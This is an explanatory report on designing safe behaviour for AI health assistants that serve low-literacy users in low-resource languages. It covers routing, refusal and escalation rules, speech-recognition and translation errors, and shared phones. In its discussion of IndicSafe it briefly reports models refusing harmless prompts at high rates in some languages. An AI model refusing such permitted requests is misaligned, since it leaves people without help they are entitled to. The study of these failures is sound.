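# Specifying safe assistant behaviour for low-literacy health users in low-resource languages

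## Who are these users, and what is a behaviour specification?

AI health assistants are programs that answer health questions in ordinary language over a phone. Health programmes in Africa and South Asia run them for patients and for community health workers, the briefly trained local people who link households to the health system. In India these workers are often ASHAs, who are supported by auxiliary nurse-midwives. Many assistants now use a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to write replies word by word. Such a model will answer almost any question, including one that a nurse would not answer before taking the patient's blood pressure. The deployer, the organisation that runs the assistant, therefore has to decide in advance which questions the assistant should decline, when it should send someone to a clinic, and how it should admit that it does not know.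 A behaviour specification is the set of written rules for what an assistant should do in given situations.

The audience is already large. For *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) worked with an Indian maternal-health charity whose programmes have reached more than 41 million caregivers and patients since 2014, and drew their test messages from about 133,000 of its WhatsApp conversations. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant of the same name that answers questions about pregnancy and newborns in English, Hindi and Assamese. Its pilot followed just under 30,000 women, half of whom got the new assistant.

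### The users

The best-documented deployments are in India. IIPS's *National Family Health Survey (NFHS-6), 2023-24* (2026), whose results are provisional, reports that about 31% of rural women and girls over the age of five have never attended school. Among rural women aged 15 to 49, 39.7% have ten or more years of schooling, compared with 61.5% of urban women. Only 57.4% of these rural women have a mobile phone that they themselves use, but 58.6% have used the internet, so some presumably went online with somebody else's phone. Many are also new to the internet. Among urban and rural women together, the share who had ever used it rose from 33.3% in the 2019–21 survey to 64.3% in this one.

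Distance and cost are harder to measure, but they probably contribute to the gaps between rural and urban care in the survey. In the countryside, 61.4% of recent mothers had at least four antenatal visits, against 75.8% in towns, and parents took 67.3% of children with fever or signs of a chest infection to a health provider, against 74.8%. Long journeys, bus fares and the loss of a day's pay could all play a part, as could other factors. Distance and cost matter for safety because they make both kinds of mistake an assistant can make about urgency more harmful. If it treats an urgent message as routine, the woman may be hours from help when she finds out. If it treats a routine message as urgent, she pays for a journey she did not need and may hesitate to make the next one.

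Low literacy, low health literacy and speaking a low-resource language often occur in the same person, but they are separate problems with different remedies.

Low literacy is difficulty with reading and writing, and deployers can work around it with speech, pictures or shorter text. *Lessons from the Frontier* (Djimeu Wouabe, Handigol and Vickers, 2025) reviews four health-chatbot pilots in Kenya, Nigeria and Peru. Users of one, a Nigerian wellbeing coach called Kem, struggled with long answers and technical terms, so its developers made the replies short and plain. They also began testing speech-to-text, because some users who found typing hard were already dictating messages in other apps.

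Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use health information, and good readers can lack it. A World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet lists circumstances in which this happens: people may not know medical terms or how their bodies work, they may have to weigh risks from statistics, or a serious diagnosis may have left them scared and confused. A schoolteacher who has never heard that a headache can be a warning sign in pregnancy needs a reply with different content, such as a question about the symptom she did not think to mention, rather than the same reply read aloud.

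A low-resource language has little text, speech or test data for building and checking AI models. This shortage is in the technology, so it affects even the most educated speakers. EmpatIA is a Peruvian chatbot for breast cancer patients recovering from surgery. Its developers looked for a language model that could converse in Quechua and Aymara, but found none good enough to adapt and stayed with Peruvian Spanish. Simpler wording would not have helped them, because they needed more data, a better model, or staff who spoke the languages.

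Users may also write in a different script from the one used in most test sets. This happens even in Hindi, which has far more data than Quechua. Of the 860 Hindi messages that Khullar and colleagues sampled, 702 were in Latin letters instead of Devanagari, the script used in most Hindi test sets. Users also code-mix, or combine two languages in one message. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) reports that the developers of a menstrual-health chatbot in Pakistan found women writing Urdu in Latin letters with English mixed in.

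### The channels, and the software behind them

An SMS reaches any phone without internet, but a single message holds only 160 Latin characters, or 70 in Devanagari. A voice call also works on a basic phone and requires no reading. The caller listens, then presses a key or speaks, but she has no record to check later or show to a nurse. WhatsApp carries long text, voice notes and pictures, but it requires mobile data and, for most people, a smartphone.

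Much of the evidence comes from WhatsApp, so it over-represents better-connected women. *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026*, from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, estimates that 72% of women in sub-Saharan Africa own a mobile phone but only 35% use mobile internet. In South Asia the figures are 76% and 51%. A WhatsApp assistant is therefore out of reach for about half of the women who own a phone in sub-Saharan Africa and about a third of those in South Asia. GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* reports that the gap between men and women is two to three times as wide in rural areas as in urban areas.

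Deployers still choose WhatsApp, and they have reasons to. The Pakistani women in *Designing Around Stigma* relied on cheap data bundles that covered social apps, and they already archived or deleted their chats to keep them private in a shared household. They avoided voice input and preferred to type, which contrasts with the Nigerian experience with dictation. Speech helps a person who cannot write easily, but a woman with relatives in the room may not want to ask her question aloud.

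The software behind the channel has changed in steps. A scripted menu offers numbered options and leads the user down a decision tree. Intent matching lets her write freely, and a program then identifies her topic and sends a reply that staff wrote beforehand. The developers of Nena, a sexual-health chatbot in Kenya, chose intent matching over generated answers because they doubted that generated answers would be accurate with the data they had, according to Djimeu Wouabe and colleagues. But users also ask questions that no script covers. The Indian platform that later hosted MATRI had accumulated free-text questions that its scripted flow could not answer, and 781 of them became test material for the new system.

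In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model writes its answer from passages fetched from approved documents. MATRI searches a collection of vetted Indian maternal-health guidance by matching both words and meaning, then re-sorts the results and gives the model the seven best passages along with the question. Over 14 days in the pilot, women assigned to the RAG assistant sent 1.57 times as many substantive messages as those assigned to the older intent-matching assistant, which is a measure of use rather than of health.

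An answer based on approved documents can still be unsound, because a passage can be on the right topic but lack the deciding detail, such as the stage of pregnancy at which a symptom becomes dangerous. Jha and colleagues built 100 test questions that each needed several passages to answer. The first ten results from the search method they adopted included at least one useful passage for 88 of the questions, but on average only 43% of all the useful passages.

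### Where the rules can sit

With a scripted menu, the script is the specification because whoever writes the replies fixes the behaviour. A model that composes new text every time needs a different kind of rule, and a deployer can find or put such rules in four places.

A deployer inherits some of its assistant's behaviour from the underlying model, because the company that trains the model shapes how readily it declines, how much it writes and how it hedges. *SIM-UT* (2026), an evaluation of three WhatsApp assistants for triage (sorting messages by how soon the person needs care), traces most of the failures it found to the underlying models. MedGemma, which Google adapted for medicine, wrote long answers full of bullet points. The developers capped its replies at 600 characters and still had to keep adjusting their instructions before the text suited a phone screen. Claude and ChatGPT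 had different faults and needed different corrections. A deployer who changes models may therefore change the assistant's behaviour without changing its own rules. MATRI's developers ran their controlled offline tests with GPT-4-Turbo but launched the pilot with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Deployers usually put their own instructions in the prompt, a text that the software sends to the model with each question. MATRI's prompt instructs the model to use only the retrieved passages and to admit when they are insufficient. It also forbids naming drug brands or prescriptions, or saying anything about the sex of the foetus, which Indian law bars clinics from disclosing. A prompt is easy to write and quick to change, but the model may not follow it, as the trouble with the length of MedGemma's answers shows.

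A router is separate software that checks the message before it reaches the model, or the reply before it reaches the user. MATRI does both. The first check looks for fixed word patterns, such as those for heavy bleeding or seizures. If none matches, it measures how close the message is in meaning to 22 descriptions of emergencies. The developers chose not to have a language model reason about the case at this stage so that failures would be predictable. The second check runs after generation and uses a label, such as "same day" or "pass", that the model must put at the start of its output. In 450 test runs the system escalated 263 times, and 160 of those escalations came from the second check, which relies on the language model's own judgement.

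Torkian and Zhou (2026), in *A Safety-First Gateway Architecture for Trusted Public Health Resource Navigation*, make the general case for keeping safety rules outside the model, because the deployer can then apply them consistently, whichever model it uses. Their prototype, a guide to maternal and child health resources in South Carolina, does not yet do this fully, since it still handles emergency language through instructions to the model and a predefined response.

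Template replies are fixed answers that experts write in advance and the system sends in place of generated text. MATRI's medical emergency template directs the user to seek care at once and states that the chatbot cannot give emergency advice. Other templates contain helpline numbers for suicidal users and for victims of domestic violence. Using fixed text prevents the model from garbling the reply, but also from adapting it to the user. MATRI's templates were at first only in English, so in early tests a user in crisis who asked a question in Hindi or Assamese could get a reply in English.

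### One message

Suppose a woman writes, "8 month chal rha hai, sir me dard hai, kya karu?" (roughly, "I'm in the eighth month, my head hurts, what should I do?"). This message is invented, in the style of real ones. For example, a user in the Khullar sample asked "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye" (what to do in the eighth month).

Headaches are common in pregnancy, and most pass. A few are a sign of pre-eclampsia, a disorder involving high blood pressure that can lead to seizures and kill mother and baby. Blurred vision or sudden swelling would make pre-eclampsia more likely. She has mentioned neither, perhaps because she has neither or because nobody told her that they matter.

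An assistant that lacks these facts can respond in three ways. Refusal is declining to give some or all of what she asked for. Escalation is telling her to seek care or passing the conversation to a person. Expressed uncertainty is saying what it does not know, with or without asking her a question. Any of the three can occur as a system like MATRI processes her message.

The software must first determine who the message is about. It searches for phrases like "months pregnant", but the user's message contains none. When it finds no cue, it defaults to pregnancy. That is correct here, but the mother of an eight-month-old baby might have begun her message in much the same words.

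The router next checks whether her message needs escalation. The relevant pattern requires both a severe headache and a vision problem, so her message does not match. The software then compares an English translation of the message with its emergency descriptions. A similarity score of 0.50 or more triggers the emergency template, a score between 0.30 and 0.50 triggers advice to get care the same day, and a message with a lower score goes to the language model. The response she gets therefore depends on how her message is translated as well as on her symptoms.

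By contrast, Khullar and colleagues instruct their models to label any localised pain, including headache, as an emergency. They also provide a label for insufficient information, but reserve it for messages too vague to match any symptom and prefer "emergency" when in doubt. The labels are used to route messages, not to advise users. Both teams drew on maternal-health experts in India, but they wrote different rules for the same complaint. How to set such thresholds is a question for later.

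If her message gets through, the software retrieves passages about headaches in pregnancy. These may cover headaches both with and without blurred vision, and her message leaves it uncertain which applies. The retrieved passages can also trigger escalation, because MATRI's prompt instructs the model to raise the alarm if danger signs appear in either the question or the passages. A guideline that mentions vision changes could therefore trigger an emergency reply to a woman who didn't report any.

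Her last two words, "kya karu", may call for a refusal, because they may well mean "which tablet should I take?" and the prompt rules out recommending a specific drug. The assistant can decline that part and still answer the rest. One reply can tell her to go to the clinic today, decline to advise on tablets, and say that the cause is unknown, since MATRI's same-day route puts a template above a generated answer.

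Each response can also be done well or badly. Jha and colleagues had experts grade replies to unclear questions, using categories that distinguished general guidance that pointed out the danger signs from specific advice given without the clarification it needed. Another category covered unhelpful refusals when the assistant could have asked a question. Asking this woman whether her sight has blurred might resolve most of the doubt, but it assumes that she still has the phone when the question arrives.

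## What gets lost when people describe symptoms in a low-resource language?

The woman with the headache typed her message. If she had spoken it, the software would have had to transcribe it, and perhaps translate it into English, before it could apply any rule about refusal or escalation. It would then have had to match her words to a symptom, allow for what she left out, and produce a reply she could follow. If each of these five steps preserved the meaning of 95% of messages, and the errors were independent, only 77% of messages would get through all five with their meaning intact. Real errors are not independent, and a later step sometimes corrects an earlier mistake, but the service can still be poor even when each step scores well.

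### Speech recognition

ASHABot, a WhatsApp assistant for community health workers in Rajasthan, ran on GPT-4 and took spoken or written questions in Hindi. Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024) report in *ASHABot* that one worker recorded a question about a newborn who was breathing slowly. The software transcribed "saans" (breath) as "saas" (mother-in-law), so the question became one about the baby's slow mother-in-law. It also transcribed "vajan" (weight) as "bhajan" (a devotional song), the tuberculosis vaccine BCG as "BCC", and Antara, an injectable contraceptive, as "Anna".

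The absurd errors were easier to catch. GPT-4 began its reply to the first question by suggesting a translation error, then answered about slow breathing. But "BCC" looks like the name of a vaccine, and the nurse-midwife who received that question assumed it was one she had never heard of and ignored it. A wrong month of pregnancy or number of tablets would look even more plausible.

Word error rate, the usual measure of speech recognition, doesn't separate harmless errors from dangerous ones. It is (S + D + I) / N, where S, D and I are the numbers of words substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words actually spoken. In a ten-word question, writing "saas" (mother-in-law) for "saans" (breath) gives an error rate of 10%, and so does dropping a filler word. A deployer needs a separate count of errors in words that change the advice, such as symptoms, drug names, numbers and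 "not".

*ASR Under the Stethoscope* (Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2025) compared eight speech recognition systems on 162 real interviews from an Indian psychiatric and neurological hospital, where most patients are poor. Staff had recorded the interviews on ordinary Android phones in busy wards and clinics. Some systems did well on Indian English but failed on code-mixed or vernacular speech. Accuracy also varied with the speaker's gender and with whether the speaker was the doctor or the patient. A deployer who wants to repeat such a test has little data to use. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026), a survey of software that takes notes during consultations, found no large public benchmark of real Indian clinical talk. Most of the existing data is synthetic or simulated.

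A service can avoid the problem by offering only a well-supported language, but this excludes most people. Ask Viamo Anything lets callers in Zambia put a spoken question to ChatGPT from any phone, without internet. It launched in English because that was the language of its speech software. Deshpande (2025), in *Voice-First Generative AI for Impact*, notes that English is the first language of only about 2% of Zambians. Even so, about 36,000 callers asked about 614,000 questions between May 2023 and January 2025, and 23% of the questions in an analysed sample were about health. The service responded to 95% of all questions, but that figure doesn't measure how many it understood. At first, many callers sent "empty" questions because they did not know what to do. The company, Viamo, got more real questions by playing examples.

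Viamo has since added pilots in French and Urdu, and its *2025 Impact Report* describes callers asking questions in their own language. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* announces a study of a similar service for health workers in Kano and Oyo states. The study should give better evidence than call counts.

The technology is improving quickly but unevenly. Gooey.AI, which sells software for chaining AI models together, publishes *Low-Resource Language Evaluations* with support from the Gates Foundation. It tests the whole process from spoken question to answer. In December 2025, African speech recognisers combined with GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 reached 85–96% accuracy in Swahili, Kikuyu and Kinyarwanda, with replies in 4 to 10 seconds. On health questions in 2026, the best combinations scored about 0.71 out of 1 in Pashto and Hausa, 0.59 in Nigerian Fulfulde and 0.55 in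 Igbo, and took 14 to 23 seconds. An LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's answers) rated how close these answers were to an expert's, so a score of 0.71 doesn't mean that 71% of them were safe. But the ranking suggests that a Fulfulde speaker gets a much worse service than a Swahili speaker, even from current models.

### Translation

Many assistants translate a question into English before searching for an answer. ASHABot's translation step once turned "ASHA", its users' job title, into "hope", the word's Hindi meaning. During the pilot, field workers asked 374 questions, and ASHABot replied that it did not know the answer to 75 of them, mainly because of translation and transcription errors.

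The developers then tried giving GPT-4 the Hindi question alone, the English translation alone, or both. It replied "I don't know" 32, 35 and 32 times, respectively, so the choice made little difference to the total. They kept both versions, and Ramjee and colleagues credit this for the assistant's recovery from errors like the slow mother-in-law. That makes sense, because "saas" (mother-in-law) looks like "saans" (breath) in Hindi, and the English translation loses that resemblance.

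Better translation software can remove much of this problem. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions in Kinyarwanda from 101 Rwandan community health workers, and linguists checked every English translation. The team used a local translation system for the first 2,784 questions, and the linguists left 586 of those translations (21%) unchanged. The team then switched to GPT-4o for the remaining 2,825, and the linguists left 2,711 (96%) unchanged. The two systems translated different questions, and some edits may have been trivial, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

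### Vernacular terms and euphemisms

A system can transcribe a patient's words perfectly and still fail to connect one of them to a symptom. *AmarDoctor* (2025), a triage app for Bengali speakers, started with 908 symptoms in English and needed more than 3,237 Bengali variations to recognise them in patients' own words, including terms from the Chittagonian and Sylheti dialects. That is between three and four expressions per symptom, and Bengali has far more speakers and text than most languages. A router that looks for fixed word patterns needs a list like this for every language it serves.

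Retrieval is also worse in low-resource languages. *AfrIFact* (2026) measured how well search models found health documents when the questions and documents were in the same language. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. One multilingual search model scored 0.63 in English, 0.42 on average across ten African languages, and 0.31 in Yoruba. A RAG assistant can therefore fail because its search step misses the passages the language model needs.

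Euphemisms are harder to list because a speaker may avoid naming the symptom at all. *HerHealthEval* (Albattra, Bahgat and colleagues, 2026) tested this by writing each question about menstruation, hormonal problems or fertility in six forms: standard, clinical, everyday, indirect, worried, and one that deliberately omitted relevant details. "I have irregular menstrual bleeding" might become "my period is all over the place" or "something about my cycle feels wrong". The 90 cases gave 540 test items each in English, French and Modern Standard Arabic.

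None of these languages is low-resource. French has abundant text, and the researchers chose Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, over the regional dialects. The experiment therefore shows how much phrasing matters under good conditions.

Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, often classified the same question differently when the wording changed. In English, it gave all six forms of a question the same urgency label in only 64% of cases and the same topic in only 16%. Some disagreement about urgency is reasonable, because the version with missing details contains less information. But the topic should rarely change because a woman sounds worried or avoids a clinical word. More is probably lost in a language that the model handles less well and whose euphemisms are not in any test set.

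### Missing context

Sometimes a question is clearly worded but lacks the details needed to answer it. ASHABot forwarded questions it could not answer to nurse-midwives, who repeatedly had this problem. Workers asked about the dose of a medicine without saying whether it was for a mother or a newborn. One asked how long a pregnant woman could safely walk, and the nurse-midwife did not answer because a woman with a high-risk pregnancy might need bed rest. ASHABot gave nurse-midwives no way to ask the workers follow-up questions.

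Training does not ensure that users ask complete questions, and a mother with a sick child will have had none. Rutunda and colleagues gave Rwandan health workers a day of training in describing a patient's situation, background, assessment and treatment, and told them to include details such as age. Nurses still rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 recordings, about a fifth, because they were incomplete, inaudible or did not follow the format.

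Health records can supply part of the information missing from a user's message. The chatbot Bablibot answered questions about childhood vaccines in Karachi by SMS and later WhatsApp, in Urdu written in Latin letters. Siddiqi, Miraj and colleagues (2024) connected it to the provincial vaccination register, as described in *Development and feasibility testing of an artificially intelligent chatbot*. If a mother's number matched a record, the program could look up her child's age and past doses, and answer "When will my child get his next injection?" without asking her anything. This works well for vaccines because their due dates depend on facts in the register, but it wouldn't help with a new symptom, such as a headache that began this morning.

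Bablibot's results show what a narrow service could do with little language data. It was built before the current generation of language models, and its developers had only a helpline's call log to train it on, so they restricted it to selected topics and passed other questions to staff. Between March 2020 and April 2021, it had 677 users and 874 conversations, and it passed 63% of conversations to a person at the first message. It handled 43% of the rest correctly, rising to 61% in the last four months after technical fixes. Its users were not quite typical of those invited. Among caregivers enrolled at clinics, mothers in the group that used it had a median of 12 years of education, compared with 10 in the group that did not.

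If neither the message nor a record contains the deciding fact, the assistant has to notice that it is missing. In *HerHealthEval*, the original model flagged 85.6% of deliberately incomplete English questions as needing clarification. After the researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on examples from women's health, it flagged 4.4%. When they repeated the fine-tuning with four times as many clarification examples, it flagged none. After fine-tuning on English, French and Arabic together, it flagged none in English or French and 1.1% in Arabic.

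This finding comes from one model. The test also counted every question with deleted details as needing clarification, and no clinician judged whether a real patient would have needed to be asked. But the collapse came with near-perfect formatting and slightly better topic labels, so a deployer who checked only those would have thought the fine-tuning had worked. A team that adapts a model to its own health data should test whether the model still asks questions.

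### The model's competence in the language

The best evidence from health workers' own questions is fairly encouraging. Rutunda and colleagues had clinicians score answers to 506 of the Rwandan questions on 11 measures, each out of five. In English, Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56, GPT-4o 4.53, o3-mini 4.49, DeepSeek R1 4.16 and Meditron-70B, an open medical model, 3.99. Meditron's output in Kinyarwanda was unusable. The other four models scored on average 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English, but still outscored the local doctors and nurses who answered the same questions.

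Those clinicians wrote shorter answers, and the evaluators seem to have preferred long, structured ones, so the comparison with people is less impressive than it looks. The comparison between languages also tested the models under easier conditions than daily use, because linguists had corrected every transcript, nurses had removed the poor questions, and no model had to hold a conversation. The result shows that models from 2024 and early 2025 could answer a clean question in Kinyarwanda, but not that they could handle a noisy voice note. Answers in Kinyarwanda also cost more, at $0.0044 each against $0.0035, because the models split its words into about 30% more pieces, though the difference hardly matters at these prices.

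The best newer models have narrowed the gap further. *HealMed* (2026) contains 1,000 medical questions in each of nine languages, including three lower-resource ones (Thai, Swahili and Zulu), and two bilingual medical experts checked each translation. GPT-5.4 scored 4.35 out of 5 for its written answers in the lower-resource languages and 4.31 in the higher-resource ones, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 3.93 in both. On questions with fixed answers, five proprietary models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, scored 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points lower in the lower-resource languages.

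None of the open or medically specialised models exceeded 60% in the lower-resource languages, where the proprietary ones scored 79–84%. Specialising in medicine did not help, and MedGemma, which the WhatsApp triage assistants in *SIM-UT* also used, was one of three medical models that lost 14 to 21 points. Across all 14 models, average accuracy was 15 points lower in Swahili than in English, and 29 points lower in Zulu.

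Many of the open models in this comparison were at least a year older than the proprietary ones, which explains part of the difference. In Gooey's 2026 tests, the best score in Igbo came from a chain that used Kimi K3, from a family of open models. A programme that has to run a model on its own servers, for privacy or cost, should still test it in the users' language before relying on its English scores.

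Models handle some low-resource languages much better than others. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), which used older models such as Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4.1, found that they sorted Swahili texts by topic almost as well as English ones, but did much worse with Wolof and Yoruba. A good result in Swahili is therefore weak evidence that a model will handle Wolof well.

#### When the safety rules are in English

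A model can also know a language well and still apply the wrong rule in it. The clearest example comes from *HerHealthEval*, where the researchers fine-tuned a model on questions labelled "routine" or "see a doctor". They labelled each question automatically by searching the doctor's original answer for English words that signalled a need for a consultation. For the French and Arabic training data, they ran the same search on the translated answers. The English words weren't there, so the search labelled most of the cases routine, and the model learned to do the same.

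The test set had 174 "see a doctor" cases in each language. The table gives the share that the model wrongly called routine.

| Language | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning in three languages | After correcting the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.718 | 0.711 | 0.590 |
| French | 0.632 | 0.994 | 0.572 |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 0.638 | 0.994 | 0.558 |

After the faulty fine-tuning, the model missed about 173 of the 174 cases in French and in Arabic, while its English results hardly changed. The researchers corrected the error by working out each label once, from the English answer, and copying it to the translations. The model then no longer missed nearly every case in French and Arabic, but it still missed more than half and still never asked for clarification. The test labels came from a keyword method instead of a clinician, so the differences between columns are more informative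 than the absolute rates.

The same mistake is easy to make outside training. Any router that looks for English phrases will do nothing when a user writes in Hindi, without reporting an error. MATRI had a mild form of this problem when its search for phrases such as "months pregnant" missed "8 month" in the headache message.

Agreement between languages can be a misleading check. After the faulty fine-tuning, the model gave all six forms of a question the same urgency label in 97.8% of French cases, up from 54.4%, because it called nearly everything routine.

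General safety tests have found the opposite problem, disagreement across languages. In *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), native speakers translated 500 prompts into 12 South Asian languages, ten models answered them, and GPT-4o labelled each reply as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. A model's replies to the same prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. Replies in Hindi and Marathi were more often labelled safe, and those in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi were more often labelled ambiguous or refusals. Some models also refused harmless prompts. The highest rate was 61.6%, for a small Mistral model in Punjabi.

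The 12.8% figure makes the models look less consistent than they are, because a single odd label out of 12 counts as disagreement. If each language had independently matched the usual label 84% of the time, all 12 would have matched in only about 12% of cases. Errors by the judge, GPT-4o, also lower the figure, since it agreed only moderately well with human annotators. On another measure of consistency in the same study, individual models scored between 58% and 85%. The models date from late 2023 to mid-2025, and only 45 of the 500 prompts were about health misinformation. Newer models may well refuse less. In *HealMed*, GPT-4o refused 1.5% of medical questions in Swahili and 2% in Zulu, while GPT-5.4 refused none in either language. *IndicSafe* gives deployers good reason not to assume that a refusal rule tested in Hindi will hold in Odia, but it's weak evidence of how often a current health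 assistant fails.

A sensible specification would keep the danger signs and the level of urgency the same in every language, but let the advice on how to get care vary. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) reviews the case for adapting medical answers to local circumstances, including infrastructure, geography and the cost of care.

### Understanding the reply

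Users may not understand even a correct answer. In *HealMed*'s tests of written answers, an LLM judge found that, averaged over ten models, 17% of the Swahili replies and 31% of the Zulu replies were partly or wholly in the wrong language, and half or more had problems with medical terms. The weaker models accounted for much of this. Fluent language can also be hard to follow. ASHABot's pilot users found its Hindi "too pure", meaning too formal. The developers replaced the translation service with GPT-4, and staff rated a sample of the new replies as easier to understand.

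Plain wording is necessary, but a patient who can read an instruction may still be unable to follow it. Lin, in *Tips from Other Journals*, summarises a 2006 study of prescription labels by T. C. Davis and colleagues, in which some patients who could read the label on a cough medicine could not count out the right number of pills for a day. Patients with low literacy had the most trouble. "Two tablets twice a day" is short and uses common words, but the reader has to work out that it means four tablets a day.

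MDedge's *low literacy limits label comprehension* points out that the study's researchers did not observe how patients took medicines at home. An accompanying editorial added that they had not allowed for poor eyesight or cognitive problems, which could also explain some of the errors. These objections weaken the explanation for the errors more than the advice, because a health worker still needs to know whether a patient can carry out the instruction, whatever the cause of any difficulty.

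*Low literacy impairs comprehension of prescription drug warning labels* (Davis, Wolf and colleagues, 2006), a companion study, found that patients at every reading level understood single-step instructions better than multi-step ones. These were American patients reading printed labels, so the results may not carry over exactly to a voice message in Hausa. They do suggest that an assistant should give one action per sentence and do the arithmetic for the user ("two in the morning, two at night"). They also suggest that if it checks her understanding, it should ask what she will do, such as how many tablets she will take tonight, because someone who can repeat the words without understanding them may still answer yes to "Did you understand?"

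### Clarifying questions and repeating back

An assistant can ask for a missing fact and repeat back what it thinks the user said. Both catch errors that more medical knowledge would not fix, but they usually require another turn from the user.

Answering extra questions is a real burden on a basic phone. In 87 of Bablibot's 874 conversations, about 10%, the user stopped replying or opened a conversation without sending a question. If one in ten users dropped out at each extra turn, three questions in a row would lose 27% of them before they got any advice. By SMS, each answer costs money unless the user has a bundle. In a voice call, a delay like the 14 to 23 seconds in Gooey's tests would recur with every question. A user who has borrowed the phone may also have to return it before answering them all.

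So the assistant should ask a question only when different answers would lead to different advice. For the woman in her eighth month, it could ask "Is your sight blurred?" and, if the message left it unclear, "Is this about you or your baby?", but it shouldn't ask about her diet. The assistant also shouldn't withhold advice until she answers, because she may never reply. It can tell her to have her blood pressure checked today, and to go immediately if her sight is blurred or her face has swollen, and then ask whether either is true.

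The question should also be easy to answer. ASHABot suggested questions that users could tap. Of the 1,761 messages they sent, 1,040 were taps, 470 were recordings and only 251 were typed. These users were choosing what to ask next, not answering a question about symptoms, but they preferred tapping strongly enough to justify offering "yes", "no" and "not sure" as buttons. On a voice call, users can press keys instead. Viamo later trained its own services to ask clarifying questions, though Deshpande gives no figures on how many callers answer them.

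Repeating a question back has a different drawback. When ASHABot couldn't answer a recorded question, it sent the worker its transcript, which let her see the error and rephrase. But some workers lost confidence once they saw how often the software transcribed them incorrectly, and a few stopped using voice for critical questions. One feared that a mistake might lead her to give the wrong vaccine. Hiding the transcript would have been a poor remedy, because her caution was reasonable.

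For many users, the assistant also shouldn't repeat back the transcript. Someone who can't read can't check it on a screen, and hearing it read aloud may not help, because "saas" sounds so much like "saans" that she could easily confirm the wrong word. Checking the transcript also won't reveal a translation error, as when "ASHA" became "hope". The assistant should instead restate the meaning it is about to act on, in everyday words and by voice if she spoke: "You're asking about a baby who is breathing slowly."

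For most questions this can be the first sentence of the answer, as it was in GPT-4's reply about the newborn. The user then needs another turn only if the assistant got it wrong. The assistant should wait for a yes when a misheard word could cause harm, mainly with drug names, doses, vaccines and ages. If one possible reading is an emergency, it should give the emergency advice first and confirm afterwards.

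Fine-tuning eliminated clarifying questions in *HerHealthEval*, and extra training examples did not restore them. The few questions an assistant must never skip, such as who the patient is and how far along she is, are therefore safer in the router, where retraining the model cannot remove them.

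## What happens when other people stand between the user and the assistant?

An intermediary is a person who asks the assistant questions on someone else's behalf, or who reads, interprets or passes on its words for them. Relatives become intermediaries when they own the phone or can read it, health workers when they ask for a patient, and nurses and doctors when the assistant sends them a question it cannot answer. Rules written for a woman alone with her own phone can fail in all of these cases. For example, "Is this about you or your baby?" is the wrong question if the person holding the phone is the woman's husband, her teenage son or a health worker.

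### Relatives and shared phones

Many women do not have a phone to themselves. Among 434 women surveyed for *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (2026), 61% used their own phone, 16% used a husband's and 14% used a child's. Of the women surveyed, 47% had searched for health information by phone without help, and another 17% had got someone else to search for them.

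African data show a similar pattern. *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021) found that women's phones were 17% more likely to be shared than men's, and rural phones 37% more likely than urban ones. Young people also shared more. In a Kenyan survey the study cites, 51% of 16- and 17-year-olds used a shared phone, which matters for any service that answers teenagers' questions about sex.

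*Intermediated technology use in developing communities* (Sambasivan, Cutrell and colleagues, 2010) studied two slums in Bangalore, where people who could not read or could not use a device relied on others who could. Some helpers entered a request, some explained what came back, and some did both. If a son does both for his mother, he describes her symptoms to the assistant and explains its advice to her in his own words.

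Relatives can take over much of the asking from patients. *CataractBot* (2024) describes the first trial of a WhatsApp assistant of the same name for patients at a Bangalore eye hospital. Of the 31 patients, 12 had no smartphone or WhatsApp, so the people accompanying them, known as attendants, used the assistant instead. Attendants sent 254 of the 343 messages. They were 37 years old on average, compared with 59 for the patients who took part, and mostly better educated. One attendant said he passed the answers on to the patient, so the patient may not have felt the need to ask.

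*Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) describes a longer deployment in which the imbalance disappeared. The 154 patients and 164 attendants asked questions about equally often, but food, bathing, exercise and screen time made up 23% of patients' messages and only 10% of attendants'. Attendants may not think to ask about everyday activities, such as whether the patient can wash his hair.

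Relatives can also read questions a woman asked the assistant herself. Sambasivan, Checkley and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy is not for me, it's for those rich women*, interviewed women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh whose families expected them to share their phones and let relatives inspect their activity. The women used phone locks, app locks, private modes and deletion to protect their privacy, or avoided the technology. Chakraborty and Garg (2025) found that married women in rural India tried to avoid being visible online but also shared their passwords. A PIN on the health chat would protect some women but expose others to suspicion, because a relative who sees the lock may ask what they are hiding.

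Six users of the Pakistani menstrual-health chatbot in *Designing Around Stigma* shared a phone with a female relative rather than a husband, four with their mother and two with a sister. Three of the six archived or deleted their chats. The developers had added no protection for shared phones beyond what WhatsApp offers.

Even good advice can endanger a woman facing violence at home. An account published by the Internet Democracy Project describes women who had helpline numbers but were afraid to use them, because a shared phone records the call and the next user can ring the number back. MATRI's fixed reply to victims of domestic violence contains a helpline number, which stays in the chat until somebody deletes it.

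### Health workers who ask for a patient

An assistant for health workers can reach households that have no phone. India has more than 1.04 million ASHAs, according to a government factsheet reported in IANS's *Over 10.40 lakh ASHAs, 10.58 lakh Anganwadi workers strengthening rural institutions* (2026), and each serves about 1,000 people. ARMMAN's *Q3 2025 2026 Impact Report* (2026) describes a chatbot that helps nurse-midwives manage high-risk pregnancies.

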